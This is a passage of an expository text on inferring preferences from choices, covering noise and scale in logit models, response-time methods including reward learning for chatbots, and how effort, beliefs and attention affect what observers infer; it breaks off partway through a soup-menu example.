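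If the evening coefficients are 1 and −1, a change in scale alone cannot explain them, because the person would now walk only one extra meter to avoid the drill. The table shows how often the person takes detours of different lengths in each case.

| Extra distance | Morning (2, −1) | Evening, lower scale (1, −0.5) | Evening, different weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 73% | 62% | 50% |
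| 1.5 m | 62% | 56% | 38% |
| 3 m | 27% | 38% | 12% |

A lower scale moves every figure toward 50%, so the person takes short detours less often and long ones more often. With the different weights, they take all three less often.

Even here, the observer can't tell which weight changed. The person may care half as much about the drill as in the morning, or they may dislike walking twice as much and choose more erratically. True weights of 2 and −2 at a scale of 0.5 also give coefficients of 1 and −1. Only the ratio of the weights doesn't depend on the scale. An observer who estimates a single coefficient in each situation has no ratio to compare, so they can't distinguish a weaker preference from noisier choices.

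### The Swait and Louviere test

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that separates the two explanations when there are several coefficients. It compares models by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices people actually made. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit. The test works as follows:

1. Fit a separate model to each situation and add the two log-likelihoods.
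2. Fit one model to both situations, with the same weights in each but a free relative scale. This means that a single number, estimated from the data, multiplies all the weights in the second situation.
3. Double the fall in log-likelihood between the first step and the second, and compare it with a chi-squared distribution. With $K$ weights, the separate models have $2K$ free numbers and the joint model has $K+1$, so the test has $K-1$ degrees of freedom. If the fall is too large to be due to chance, the relative weights differ between the situations.
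4. If it is not, fit the joint model again with the same scale in both situations. If this fits significantly worse than the model with a free scale, the situations differ in scale.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) make these comparisons in *Discrete choice models*, using survey answers from 52 members of fishing organizations in Chile. The survey gave seven possible reasons for not monitoring the areas where these organizations have fishing rights. Each question listed four of them, and respondents chose the most important and the least important. If a person has a single ranking of the reasons, both choices should reflect it.

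One ranking of the reasons could explain both the "most important" and "least important" answers, if people were less consistent when picking the least important reason. Separate models for the two sets of answers had a combined log-likelihood of −852.05, while a joint model with one set of weights and one scale reached −863.46. Doubling the difference gives 22.82, above the 5% significance threshold of 12.59, which on its own would suggest that people ranked the reasons differently depending on the question. But when the relative scale was free to vary, the joint model reached −855.25, and the statistic fell to 6.39, below the threshold of 11.07. The scale for the "least important" answers was 0.37 times the scale for the others, and a smaller scale means less consistent choices.

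This result shows why ignoring scale is a mistake, but Davis and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, because almost any preferences can pass the test if one set of choices is noisy enough. In a survey about making up for damage to marine wildlife, they separated 68 people who seemed to have answered at random from the other 250. The test did not reject the hypothesis that the two groups had the same preferences. Multiplying the larger group's weights by about 0.00000002 makes every option almost equally likely, which fits the random answers.

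The test can also miss a less extreme difference in preferences. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four features. The first group cared about all four, though only slightly about two of them. The second group did not care about those two and chose more erratically. The test statistic was 0.02, against a threshold of 7.81, so the test did not detect the difference in preferences. They also show that an analyst's findings can depend on which group's scale is set to 1. In the simulation, all four features look significant if the analyst uses the first group's scale, but only two do with the second group's.

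The Chilean result is also weaker than it looks. When Davis and colleagues let the noise differ between groups of respondents, they estimated that 75% of people had no clear preference among the reasons except an aversion to one of them. These people's choices of the least important reason were indistinguishable from random. The "least important" answers passed the test partly because they contained so little information. An analyst should therefore report how noisy each set of choices is and check whether the noisier set shows any preferences on its own.

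### Differences between people

The same problem arises when analysts compare people. Many use a mixed logit model, which gives each person their own weights and usually assumes that these weights follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) argue that analysts who do this often mistake differences in scale for differences in taste. Two people differ only in scale if they care about the same features in the same proportions but one chooses much more erratically.

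Fiebig and colleagues compared three models on ten sets of survey data about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. The models were the mixed logit, a model in which people differ only in scale, and a model that combined the two. On two standard measures that penalize extra parameters, the combined model did best in seven data sets and the scale-only model in the other three. The two models with scale differences described people who decided almost entirely on one feature, and people who seemed to choose nearly at random, better than the mixed logit did. Scale seemed to matter more in choices about medicine and phones than in the others, perhaps because those choices were more complicated, though they call this idea preliminary.

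Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that some people probably choose more erratically than others, but deny that random coefficients models can measure how much. A person who chooses less erratically has a higher scale, which means larger coefficients on everything, so differences in scale make coefficients rise and fall together across people. But tastes can produce the same pattern, since people who care a lot about comfort on a train may also care a lot about speed. A mixed logit with correlated coefficients already allows for both possibilities. Hess and Rose argue that when a model with a separate scale term fits better, it does so because it allows a more flexible distribution of coefficients, and the better fit does not show whether the variation came from scale or tastes.

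Hess and Rose seem right about what the better fit can show. Fiebig and colleagues themselves say that choice data cannot distinguish people who differ only in scale from people whose weights are all larger or smaller by the same factor. Their results are still useful for prediction and a good reason to distrust a simple mixed logit with independent weights, but we cannot tell from them what share of the variation between people is noise.

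The objection only partly applies to a comparison between two known situations. Hess and Rose exempt models in which scale depends on something the analyst has measured, including features of the person or the choice. The Swait and Louviere test qualifies because the analyst knows which situation each choice came from. Even then, Hess and Rose warn that differences in taste that the model leaves out can look like differences in scale. Comparing the same people in both situations can reduce this risk, ideally with enough choices from each person to estimate their weights separately. Surveys can sometimes collect that many choices, but records of ordinary purchases rarely contain them.

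### What noise cannot reverse

A change in scale can make a preference look weaker or stronger, but it can't make a person usually choose the option they like less. If option A has a higher utility than option B, the person chooses B only when the noise favors B by more than the difference in utility. If the noise is symmetric (as likely to favor B by any given amount as to favor A by that amount), this happens less than half the time. More noise brings the share of A choices closer to 50%, but never below it. In the table of detours, the person takes the 1.5-meter detour on 62% of mornings. A lower scale can bring this down to 56% or 51%, but not to 38%.

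A switch from mostly choosing A to mostly choosing B is much better evidence about a person's preferences than a change in how often they choose A while still choosing it most of the time, provided that the observer has seen enough choices. A person who prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time will choose B more often than A in about 17% of runs of ten choices, but in less than 2% of runs of 100.

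The rule applies to each person separately, and a change in the amount of noise can by itself reverse a group's majority. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B by 0.5 units of utility and 40 people prefer B to A by 4 units. At a scale of 5, about 55% of all choices are for A. At a scale of 0.5, the people who slightly prefer A choose almost at random while the others still mostly choose B, so the share for A falls to about 38%. Nobody's preferences have changed, and each person is still more likely to choose the option they prefer.

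The noise also has to be symmetric, which isn't always the case. In a second run of the color experiment, each of the two boxes was redder equally often, but the subject clicked one about 60% of the time, perhaps because of a dominant eye or because the mouse moved more easily that way. When two options are close in utility, a bias like this can make a person choose the worse one most of the time, and it may not be possible to detect the bias from choices alone.

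## What response times add

If the noise in a person's choices is asymmetric, even exact choice frequencies can suggest the wrong preference. Suppose that at any moment the person values option x 1 unit more than option y with probability 0.6, and 2 units less with probability 0.4. They pick x 60% of the time, but y is better on average by 0.2 units, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell this person from someone who picks x 60% of the time because they like it better. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that the observer can often do better by also recording how long each choice takes.

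Asymmetric noise can come from ordinary changes of mood. In an example from the 2018 working version of *Time Will Tell*, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20, and their attitude to risk varies from moment to moment. They take the sure dollar 60% of the time. Yet the gamble is better on average, by about 0.05 units of utility, because it is never worse by more than 0.83 units and is sometimes better by as much as 2.31.

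This average depends on how we compare the person's utilities at different moments. The example gives the sure dollar a utility of 1 at every moment. If we instead give the $20 prize a utility of 1 at every moment, the sure dollar comes out ahead by about 0.05. Someone might also object that this person prefers the dollar 60% of the time, and that there is no further fact about what they prefer overall. Response times let us compare utilities across moments, but only if the same difference in utility always leads to the same response time.

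### The response-time criterion

People tend to decide faster when the options differ more in value. Psychologists have found this when people judge which of two numbers is larger, and when they choose between colors, between gambles, and between money now and money later. Close values take longer to tell apart, so people spend longest on the choices where least is at stake.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer assume that the time a choice takes depends on the size of the utility difference at that moment, with larger differences leading to faster choices. They don't need to know the exact relationship. Let $p$ be the probability that the person picks x, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of x-choices and y-choices that the person makes within $t$ seconds. The person prefers x, or is at worst indifferent, if at every time $t$

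$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t)$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ simplifies the condition. Within any time limit the observer sets, the person must choose x at least as often as y.

To see why this works, let $D$ be the utility of x minus the utility of y at a given moment. The choices that the person makes within a time limit are those where $D$ was larger than some size $s$ in either direction. If x-choices are at least as common at every limit, then for every $s$, $D$ is at least as likely to be above $s$ as below $-s$. The average of $D$ is

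$$E[D] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D \ge s) - P(D \le -s)\big]\,ds$$

so it can't be negative. In the opening example, the person picks y only when the difference is 2 units, so every y-choice is faster than every x-choice and the condition fails, as it should.

The table shows two invented records of 100 choices. In both, the person picks x 60 times and y 40 times, and the x-choices take the same amount of time.

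| Time limit | x-choices so far | y-choices so far, first record | y-choices so far, second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 36 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 seconds | 51 | 36 | 38 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The first record meets the criterion at every time limit shown, even though the y-choices are slightly faster. The person makes 20% of their x-choices within a second. Since $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5, the criterion allows up to 30% of their y-choices to be that fast, and 25% are. In the second record they make 50% of their y-choices within a second, so that record fails, although it meets the criterion at the other limits.

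Meeting the criterion confirms that the person prefers their more frequent choice, and failing it leaves the question open. When $p$ is above one half, the criterion can never show that the person prefers y, because x-choices are always more common once there is no time limit. A small sample can also fail by chance, since a single very quick y-choice is enough.

With enough data, an analyst who believes that noise is symmetric loses nothing by using the criterion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the person prefers x, and speed depends on the utility difference in the way they assume, then data from any model with symmetric noise, such as the logit choice rule, will satisfy the criterion.

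### Predicting choices the observer has not seen

If noise is symmetric, the observer can tell from choices alone that the person prefers whichever option they pick more often. Response times can then help the observer infer which option the person prefers in pairs the observer has never seen them choose between.

Suppose the person usually picks $a$ over a reference option $z$, and usually picks $b$ over $z$, but the observer has never offered them a choice between $a$ and $b$. To predict that choice, the observer needs to know which option beats $z$ by more on average. Under symmetric noise, $a$'s advantage over $z$ is above its average half the time. The person always picks $a$ at these moments, and these are their fastest $a$-choices. If they pick $a$ over $z$ with probability $p$, these choices make up a share $1/(2p)$ of all their $a$-choices. The time by which they have made this share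 of their $a$-choices is therefore their response time when $a$'s advantage is exactly average. The observer can calculate the same time for $b$, and the option with the shorter time has the larger average advantage over $z$.

For example, suppose the person picks a over z 70% of the time and makes the fastest 71% of those choices within 1.2 seconds. They pick b over z 80% of the time and make the fastest 62.5% of those choices within 2 seconds. The observer should conclude that the person prefers a to b, even though b beats z more often. That difference may arise just because the comparison between b and z is less noisy.

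If the analyst also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, they can predict how often the person will pick a over b. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* gives the accuracy of both methods in the 2021 paper, which used data on snack choices. The ranking method correctly predicted 80.7% of choices between new pairs. The predicted frequencies were off by 24 percentage points on average, slightly worse than the 21 points another researcher had achieved with a more detailed model of the decision process.

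Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tested the methods on gambles. In one data set, 60 people each made 960 choices, and in the other, 30 people each made 200 choices in a brain scanner. The ranking method correctly predicted 76% of new choices in the first data set and 72% in the second, while no standard method got above 60% in the first or 59% in the second. But the standard methods used a fixed formula to describe each person's attitude to risk, so part of the gap may come from that restriction and not from the missing response times. When the researchers predicted frequencies instead, a different standard method did better than theirs in each data set.

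### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to explain why speed, choice and strength of preference are connected, which the criterion leaves largely unexplained. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until they have enough to decide. A running total of the evidence starts at zero and drifts toward the better option at a rate $v$, the utility of x minus the utility of y, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks x if the total reaches $a$, and y if it reaches $-a$. The distance $a$ represents caution, because a more cautious person waits for more evidence.

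The model gives formulas for the probability of picking x and the average decision time:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\,\big(P(x)-P(y)\big)$$

The first formula is the logit choice rule with a scale of $2a$, so someone who is less cautious chooses more erratically. The table shows the formulas' results for some invented values, with time in arbitrary units.

| | Utility difference $v$ | Caution $a$ | Picks x | Average decision time |
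|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Weaker preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Less caution | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Stronger preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Much stronger preference | 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| Weaker preference, more caution | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

A fall from 88% to 73% could again come from a weaker preference or from noisier choices, but in this model we can tell which from the response times. A weaker preference makes decisions slower, while less caution or more noise in the evidence makes them faster.

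Response times are most useful when a preference is strong. Raising the utility difference from 2 to 4 barely changes a person's choices, because they were already picking x nearly every time, but it halves the decision time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping a product probably dislikes it less.

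### Learning rewards from response times

Developers of chatbots and image generators often train a reward model, which scores possible outputs, on records of which of two outputs people liked better. These records usually leave out how long people took. Rearranging the second formula of the drift-diffusion model shows how the times could help:

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{P(x)-P(y)}{E[T]}$$

If we count each choice of x as +1 and each choice of y as −1, the person's average choice divided by their average decision time gives the utility difference between x and y relative to the person's caution. Li and colleagues calculated this ratio for each pair of options and fitted a linear utility function to the results. In simulations based on three sets of human data, their method found the best option more reliably than a method that used only choices.

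Large data sets often contain each comparison only once, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by first making a rough estimate $\hat r$ of the reward difference from choices and a prediction $\hat t$ of the average time. They then look for the reward difference $r$ that makes the average of

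$$\big(Y - (T-\hat t\,)\,\hat r - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

as small as possible, where $Y$ is the choice (+1 or −1) and $T$ is the time it took. If $\hat t$ is slightly wrong, the error mostly cancels out, because $\hat t$ is added once multiplied by $\hat r$ and subtracted once multiplied by $r$, and the two are similar.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. Their method also had lower errors in experiments, including one on a collection of about 500,000 generated images. However, they simulated the choices between images, and they simulated all of the response times with the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people decide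 as the model describes, but they don't test whether people decide that way.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker assumption. It ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as all the comparisons by one person, and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in utility. Ranking within a group keeps a person who is slow at everything from appearing to have weak preferences. With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone.

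Kaufmann and colleagues had less success with real response times. Adding the times to 227 crowdworkers' comparisons of chatbot answers did not improve the reward model. The workers also had to rate how strong each preference was and justify it, and the researchers suspect this obscured the time spent on the choice itself. When they instead used agreement between workers as the sign of a strong preference, the ranking method raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, so the earlier result was probably due to the response times rather than the method.

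Two other papers found gains with real response times from simpler tasks. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used choices by 100 people between some money now and $10 later. They estimated how much weight each person put on money and delay from that person's first 100 choices, then predicted the remaining 40 or so. The estimated weights minimized the average of $Tg^2/2 - Yg$, where $T$ is the response time, $Y$ is the choice, and $g$ is the ratio of average choice to average time that the weights imply. Using response times reduced the error rate from 7.54% to 6.27%, or about one fewer mistake in every 80 predictions.

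Including response times also changed what Echenique and colleagues inferred about people's preferences. For almost 90% of participants, the model with response times gave a higher discount factor, meaning greater patience. The model's better predictions are some reason to trust these estimates, but the improvement was small.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to read a few examples of a person's choices and predict the next one. They wanted a model that could adapt to a new person without retraining. In one version, they divided the number representing each choice by the time the choice took. They tested both versions on 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food at random from the pair they picked. With 16 examples from people who were not in the training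 data, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, the gain was only 2.4 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their model can't always adapt correctly to a new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. This limit comes from the simplified model, not from choice data. If people follow the logit rule, as the proof assumes, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices would recover their weights.

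### What else affects speed

Reading time can make a strong preference look weak. If a person reads two chatbot answers for 1.5 seconds and then decides in 0.5 seconds, treating the full 2 seconds as decision time makes the estimated utility difference a quarter of what it should be. Researchers who study choices between images often subtract the same reading time from every response. Sawarni and colleagues point out that this may not work for text, because reading time can depend on the text.

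Fatigue and distraction also slow people down. If interruptions are equally likely during any choice, they add noise to the data without necessarily biasing it, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their criterion can still work despite some such noise. Fatigue is more of a problem when it affects some comparisons more than others, for example because the person always sees the same pairs at the end of a long session. Varying the order of the questions helps prevent this.

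Habits and biases are harder to deal with, because they can make a choice both frequent and fast. In the drift-diffusion model, a bias toward one box, as in the color experiment, could start the running total closer to one side. The person then chooses that side more often and more quickly, even if they like both options equally. Their choices would pass the response-time criterion, and the observer would wrongly infer a preference. Experimenters can detect such a bias by swapping the positions of the options, but they can't easily do the same for a habit of picking a familiar brand.

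People may also be more cautious in one situation than in another, for example because one has a deadline. The ratio of average choice to average time measures $v/a$, so it rises when people become less cautious, even if their preferences stay the same. This matters less within one situation, because a person's caution affects all the estimated differences equally and does not change their order. In one of the data sets on gambles, people made some choices with a four-second limit and others without one. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found that their ranking method kept its advantage in both conditions.

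### When speed changes but choices do not

Suppose a person picks x 88% of the time in two situations but takes four times as long in the second. In the drift-diffusion model, how often they pick x depends only on the product of caution $a$ and the utility difference $v$, so this product is the same in both situations. Taking four times as long means that caution doubled and the utility difference halved. The first and last rows of the table of invented values show this case.

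It would be quite a coincidence for these two changes to cancel out exactly. The person may instead have been tired, so that their whole decision process ran at a quarter of its usual speed. The drift-diffusion formulas can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure utility and caution relative to the noise per second, which they set to 1. This is another form of the scale problem. The person may also have spent longer reading the options or moving their hand, which would not affect their choices.

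A change in speed is better evidence about preferences when the person makes the same choice almost every time, because their choices would then barely change even if the preference became much stronger or weaker. For example, someone might always walk around a drill or a laptop on the floor, but hesitate half as long before going around the laptop. They may care more about the laptop, but they may also have seen it sooner or been more alert that day. The observer can check for alertness by timing the person's unrelated choices on the trip with the drill and the trip with the laptop. If the person also made those choices twice as fast on the trip with the laptop, the shorter hesitation is weak evidence of how much they care about it.

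## Differences in ability, cost, belief and attention

A person can act differently even when their preferences, and how carefully they decide, have not changed. An action may have become unavailable to them, or it may now take more money, time or effort. They may expect a different result from it, or they may not notice that it is an option. Any of these could lead the person with the can to go around the drill.

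### Where each explanation fits in the choice model

A version of the logit choice rule has a place for each of these explanations:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\mu U_a}}{\sum_{k \in N} e^{\mu U_k}}, \qquad U_a = \sum_o b(o \mid a)\,R(o) - C(a)$$

Here $b(o \mid a)$ is the probability the person gives to outcome $o$ if they take action $a$, $R(o)$ is the reward they get from that outcome, and $C(a)$ is what the action costs them. The person chooses from $N$, the set of actions they notice among the available actions $A$.

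| Explanation | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| The action is unavailable | $a$ drops out of $A$ |
| The action costs more | $C(a)$ rises |
| The person believes something different | $b(o \mid a)$ changes |
| The person does not notice the option | $a$ is in $A$ but not in $N$ |

The rewards $R$ are the same in every row. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists use a similar model to infer both preferences and beliefs from a series of choices. That model has a set of feasible actions in each state, a single reward for each action, and probabilities of what happens next, which represent the person's beliefs.

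A single situation often can't separate these explanations. An action has probability zero if it is unavailable or if the person doesn't notice it, and its probability approaches zero as its cost rises. Cost depends both on how much work the action takes and on how much the person minds work. Minding work is arguably a preference too, but not the preference about drills that the observer of the detour wants to learn about.

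### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people interpret each other's behavior by assuming that everyone chooses the plan with the highest expected reward minus expected cost, and does nothing if every plan's expected cost exceeds its expected reward. An observer can then work backward from what someone did, or refused to do, to the rewards and costs that would explain it. Because the theory is about how people think others decide, it could describe our intuitions well even where those intuitions are wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that utility theory often fails to predict how people behave in economic settings.

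A single refusal does not separate the effects of reward and cost. A colleague who turns down a free coffee three floors up, in a building with no lift, may not care much for coffee, or may love coffee but find stairs painful. The table gives invented values for each case, with a scale of 1 and a utility of zero for staying put.

| | Reward of coffee | Cost of stairs | Goes upstairs | Cost of walking next door | Goes next door |
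|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest in coffee | 1 | 4 | 5% | 2 | 27% |
| Painful stairs | 6 | 9 | 5% | 2 | 98% |

In both cases the coffee upstairs has a utility of −3, so a refusal is equally likely and doesn't help the observer tell which explanation is right. If the coffee is in the next room instead, the person's choice does help. Going next door favors the painful stairs by about 3.7 to 1. A second refusal favors a lack of interest in coffee by about 40 to 1, because someone who loves coffee would hardly ever turn it down when it is so easy to get.

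The observer has to know that the second trip is easy for this person. If a bad hip raised the cost of the walk next door from 2 to 5, even the coffee lover would go only 73% of the time. Changing the reward can also help the observer tell a difficult action from an impossible one. An offer of $50 might get someone with a sore hip up the stairs, but not someone in a wheelchair.

Agreeing to do something is ambiguous in the same way. *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Sally, who climbs over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies, or she may climb so well that even a mediocre cookie is worth the trouble.

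### What children and infants infer from effort

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether five- and six-year-olds consider effort when judging what someone likes. They showed the children a puppet, Ernie, who could climb a short box easily but struggled with a tall one. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box, he took the watermelon. He chose each fruit once, so counting his choices would not reveal a preference, but 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. For a control group, the experimenters put the fruit beside the boxes, where Ernie could easily reach it, and 7 of 16 children picked the corresponding fruit. Guessing would produce 12 or more correct answers out of 16 only about 4% of the time, but the groups were small, and chance could fairly easily explain the difference between them.

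In a second experiment, two puppets both took a cookie when a cookie and a cracker were on a short box, and both switched to the cracker when the cookie moved to a tall box. The children knew that Cookie Monster preferred cookies, that Grover liked both treats equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. When the experimenter asked which puppet could not climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. Grover gave up nothing by taking the cracker, so his switch is not evidence that he couldn't climb. Cookie Monster gave up a treat he liked better, and an inability to climb would explain why. In another group, which saw a version where Grover had the strong preference instead, 13 of 16 children answered correctly.

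The children could also set up an informative test themselves. The experimenter gave them one treat that a puppet liked a lot and one that it liked less, and asked them to place the treats to find out whether the puppet could climb. Fourteen of the 16 children put the better treat on the tall box. The puppet would have taken that treat from the short box whether or not it could climb, so putting it there would not have tested its ability. A later account of this work, *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2015), reports four experiments with 96 children in total.

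Even two-year-olds seem to excuse someone for not helping when helping would take more effort. In a study that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, toddlers watched one puppet get a toy to play music on the first try, while another needed several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers preferred to play with the more competent puppet but judged the other one nicer.

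In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether this reasoning starts before children can talk. Infants watched a cartoon circle that could jump over barriers to reach a square or a triangle. The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back from a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back from a high one. So it reached each target equally often and gave up on each equally often. Then the barriers disappeared, and the circle went to one of the targets.

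Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, and they looked longer when the circle went to the square, which it had made less effort to reach. Two more experiments replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and with gaps of different widths.

| Obstacle | Infants | Average looking time, less-effort target | Average looking time, more-effort target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
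| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The researchers had not predicted the direction of the difference in the first experiment, but they had for the other two. Changing the obstacle helped rule out simpler explanations. With gaps, for example, the circle didn't have to climb higher for one target than for the other, so infants could not have relied on a rule that agents go higher for things they like.

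The medium obstacle is the most informative part of this design. The circle crossed it for the triangle but refused to cross it for the square. The effort required was the same both times, so only the reward could differ. An infant might have worked out the circle's preference from those two events alone.

Effort can also mislead observers about what a person wants. People who cross town for dinner may want the company more than the food. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes two studies, with 481 and 237 participants, that used stories about two people eating together. Participants' inferences about how much the two wanted the food, and about how burdensome their actions were, both depended on how close the relationship was.

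### False beliefs and poor planning

People act on the rewards and costs they expect, which may differ from the real ones. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed four-year-olds two puppets who each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children could tell that this puppet had never seen the fruits before. If it later picks the cucumber, it will have changed its choice because it learned more about rambutans, though its tastes may not have changed.

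An observer who doesn't know what a person believes has to infer beliefs and preferences together. Evans and colleagues do this for their diner, who can choose between a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and a donut store. Their model also allows for temptation, by assuming that people discount later rewards hyperbolically. A reward that is $d$ steps away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ sets how strongly the person discounts.

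This kind of discounting can make a person change plans partway through. Suppose a meal at the cafe is worth 12 to the diner, a donut is worth 6, and $k$ is 1 per minute. At the start, the donut store is three minutes away and the cafe is five, so the donut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 12/6 = 2. The diner sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donut counts for 6, while the meal, still two minutes away, counts for 12/3 = 4. The diner goes in and has a donut, although the meal is worth twice as much to them.

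Evans and colleagues call a diner naive if they don't predict this. A sophisticated diner does, and may take a longer route to avoid the donuts. If that route takes six minutes, the cafe counts for 12/7, or about 1.7, which is still more than the donut's 1.5. Two people with the same preferences can therefore take different routes and eat different meals only because one predicts their own behavior better.

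The model infers all this from a route by assigning probabilities to many possible diners. Each diner is a combination of utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a discount strength, a noise level, and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting). The model starts with a prior that treats all values within a fixed range as equally likely, then updates it on the route by Bayes's rule.

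Suppose the diner heads for the cafe but ends up at the donut store. A slightly nearer branch of the same donut chain was open, so someone who only wanted a donut should have gone there. Under the model, the diner was either very erratic or naive. If the diner was naive, they must like the cafe more than donuts, because they set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way.

Beliefs make the inference less certain. Among diners who are confident that the noodle shop is open, those who love noodles are the most likely to take the long route. But if the diner who took it knew the shop was closed, that choice isn't evidence for or against a love of noodles.

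Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgments. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the diner preferred the cafe and knew the diner's beliefs were accurate. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the stop at the donut store, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the long route. In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the donut stop and 40 for the long route. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. This is a fairly easy test, since it had only four categories, one of which was "other".

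In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings on which the diner mostly chose donuts, and 54% of them thought the diner preferred the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this may not be a majority. Still, if people had assumed that the most frequent choice was the favorite, hardly anyone would have picked the cafe.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard. The diner is invented, so there is no true preference to check against, and people could share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

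Later work extends the approach to people who plan badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models a person who plans only a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again, whereas most earlier models assume that a person knows the best plan and sometimes slips when carrying it out. Someone with limited planning may walk into a dead end and turn back, or use their only key on the wrong door and lose any chance of getting what they want. An observer who allows for this can still work out where the person was trying to go, but one who treated every step as nearly optimal would conclude that they wanted to be in the dead end.

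*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for inferring a goal $g$ and a series of beliefs $b_0, b_1, \dots$ together. If the observer can see the true state of the world $s_t$ at every step, it simplifies to

$$P(g, b_{0:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\,P(b_0 \mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)\,P(b_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)$ measures how well an action fits the person's goal and what they believed just before acting. The term $P(b_t \mid s_t)$ measures how plausible it is that they would hold that belief, given what was really there. Without this second term, an observer could explain any action by inventing a strange enough belief.

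Even so, behavior can't reveal everything about beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study AI systems that act on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on what an observer can predict about such a system in a new environment from its past behavior alone.

### Options the person did not notice

Revealed preference theory assumes that a shopper who buys one brand has seen the others on the shelf. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how an observer can sometimes infer both what a person noticed and what they prefer.

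Their method needs an assumption about attention, because otherwise the observer could always say that the person noticed only what they chose. They assume that taking away an option the person had not noticed does not change which other options they notice. Writing $N(S)$ for the options the person notices in a menu $S$,

$$\text{if } x \notin N(S), \text{ then } N(S \setminus x) = N(S)$$

Someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers will consider the same three if the tenth cheapest goes out of business. Similarly, someone who reads only the first page of search results will see the same results if one on a later page is removed.

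Now suppose a person chooses $x$ from a menu, but chooses something else when an unchosen option $y$ is removed. Their preferences are fixed and $x$ is still available, so the set of options they noticed must have changed. By the assumption, removing $y$ could not have changed that set if they had overlooked $y$. So they noticed $y$ and chose $x$ anyway, which means they prefer $x$ to $y$.

Consider a diner who orders soup from four different menus:

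| Menu | Order |
|---|---|
| Tomato, lentil, onion | Tomato |
| Tomato, lentil | Tomato |
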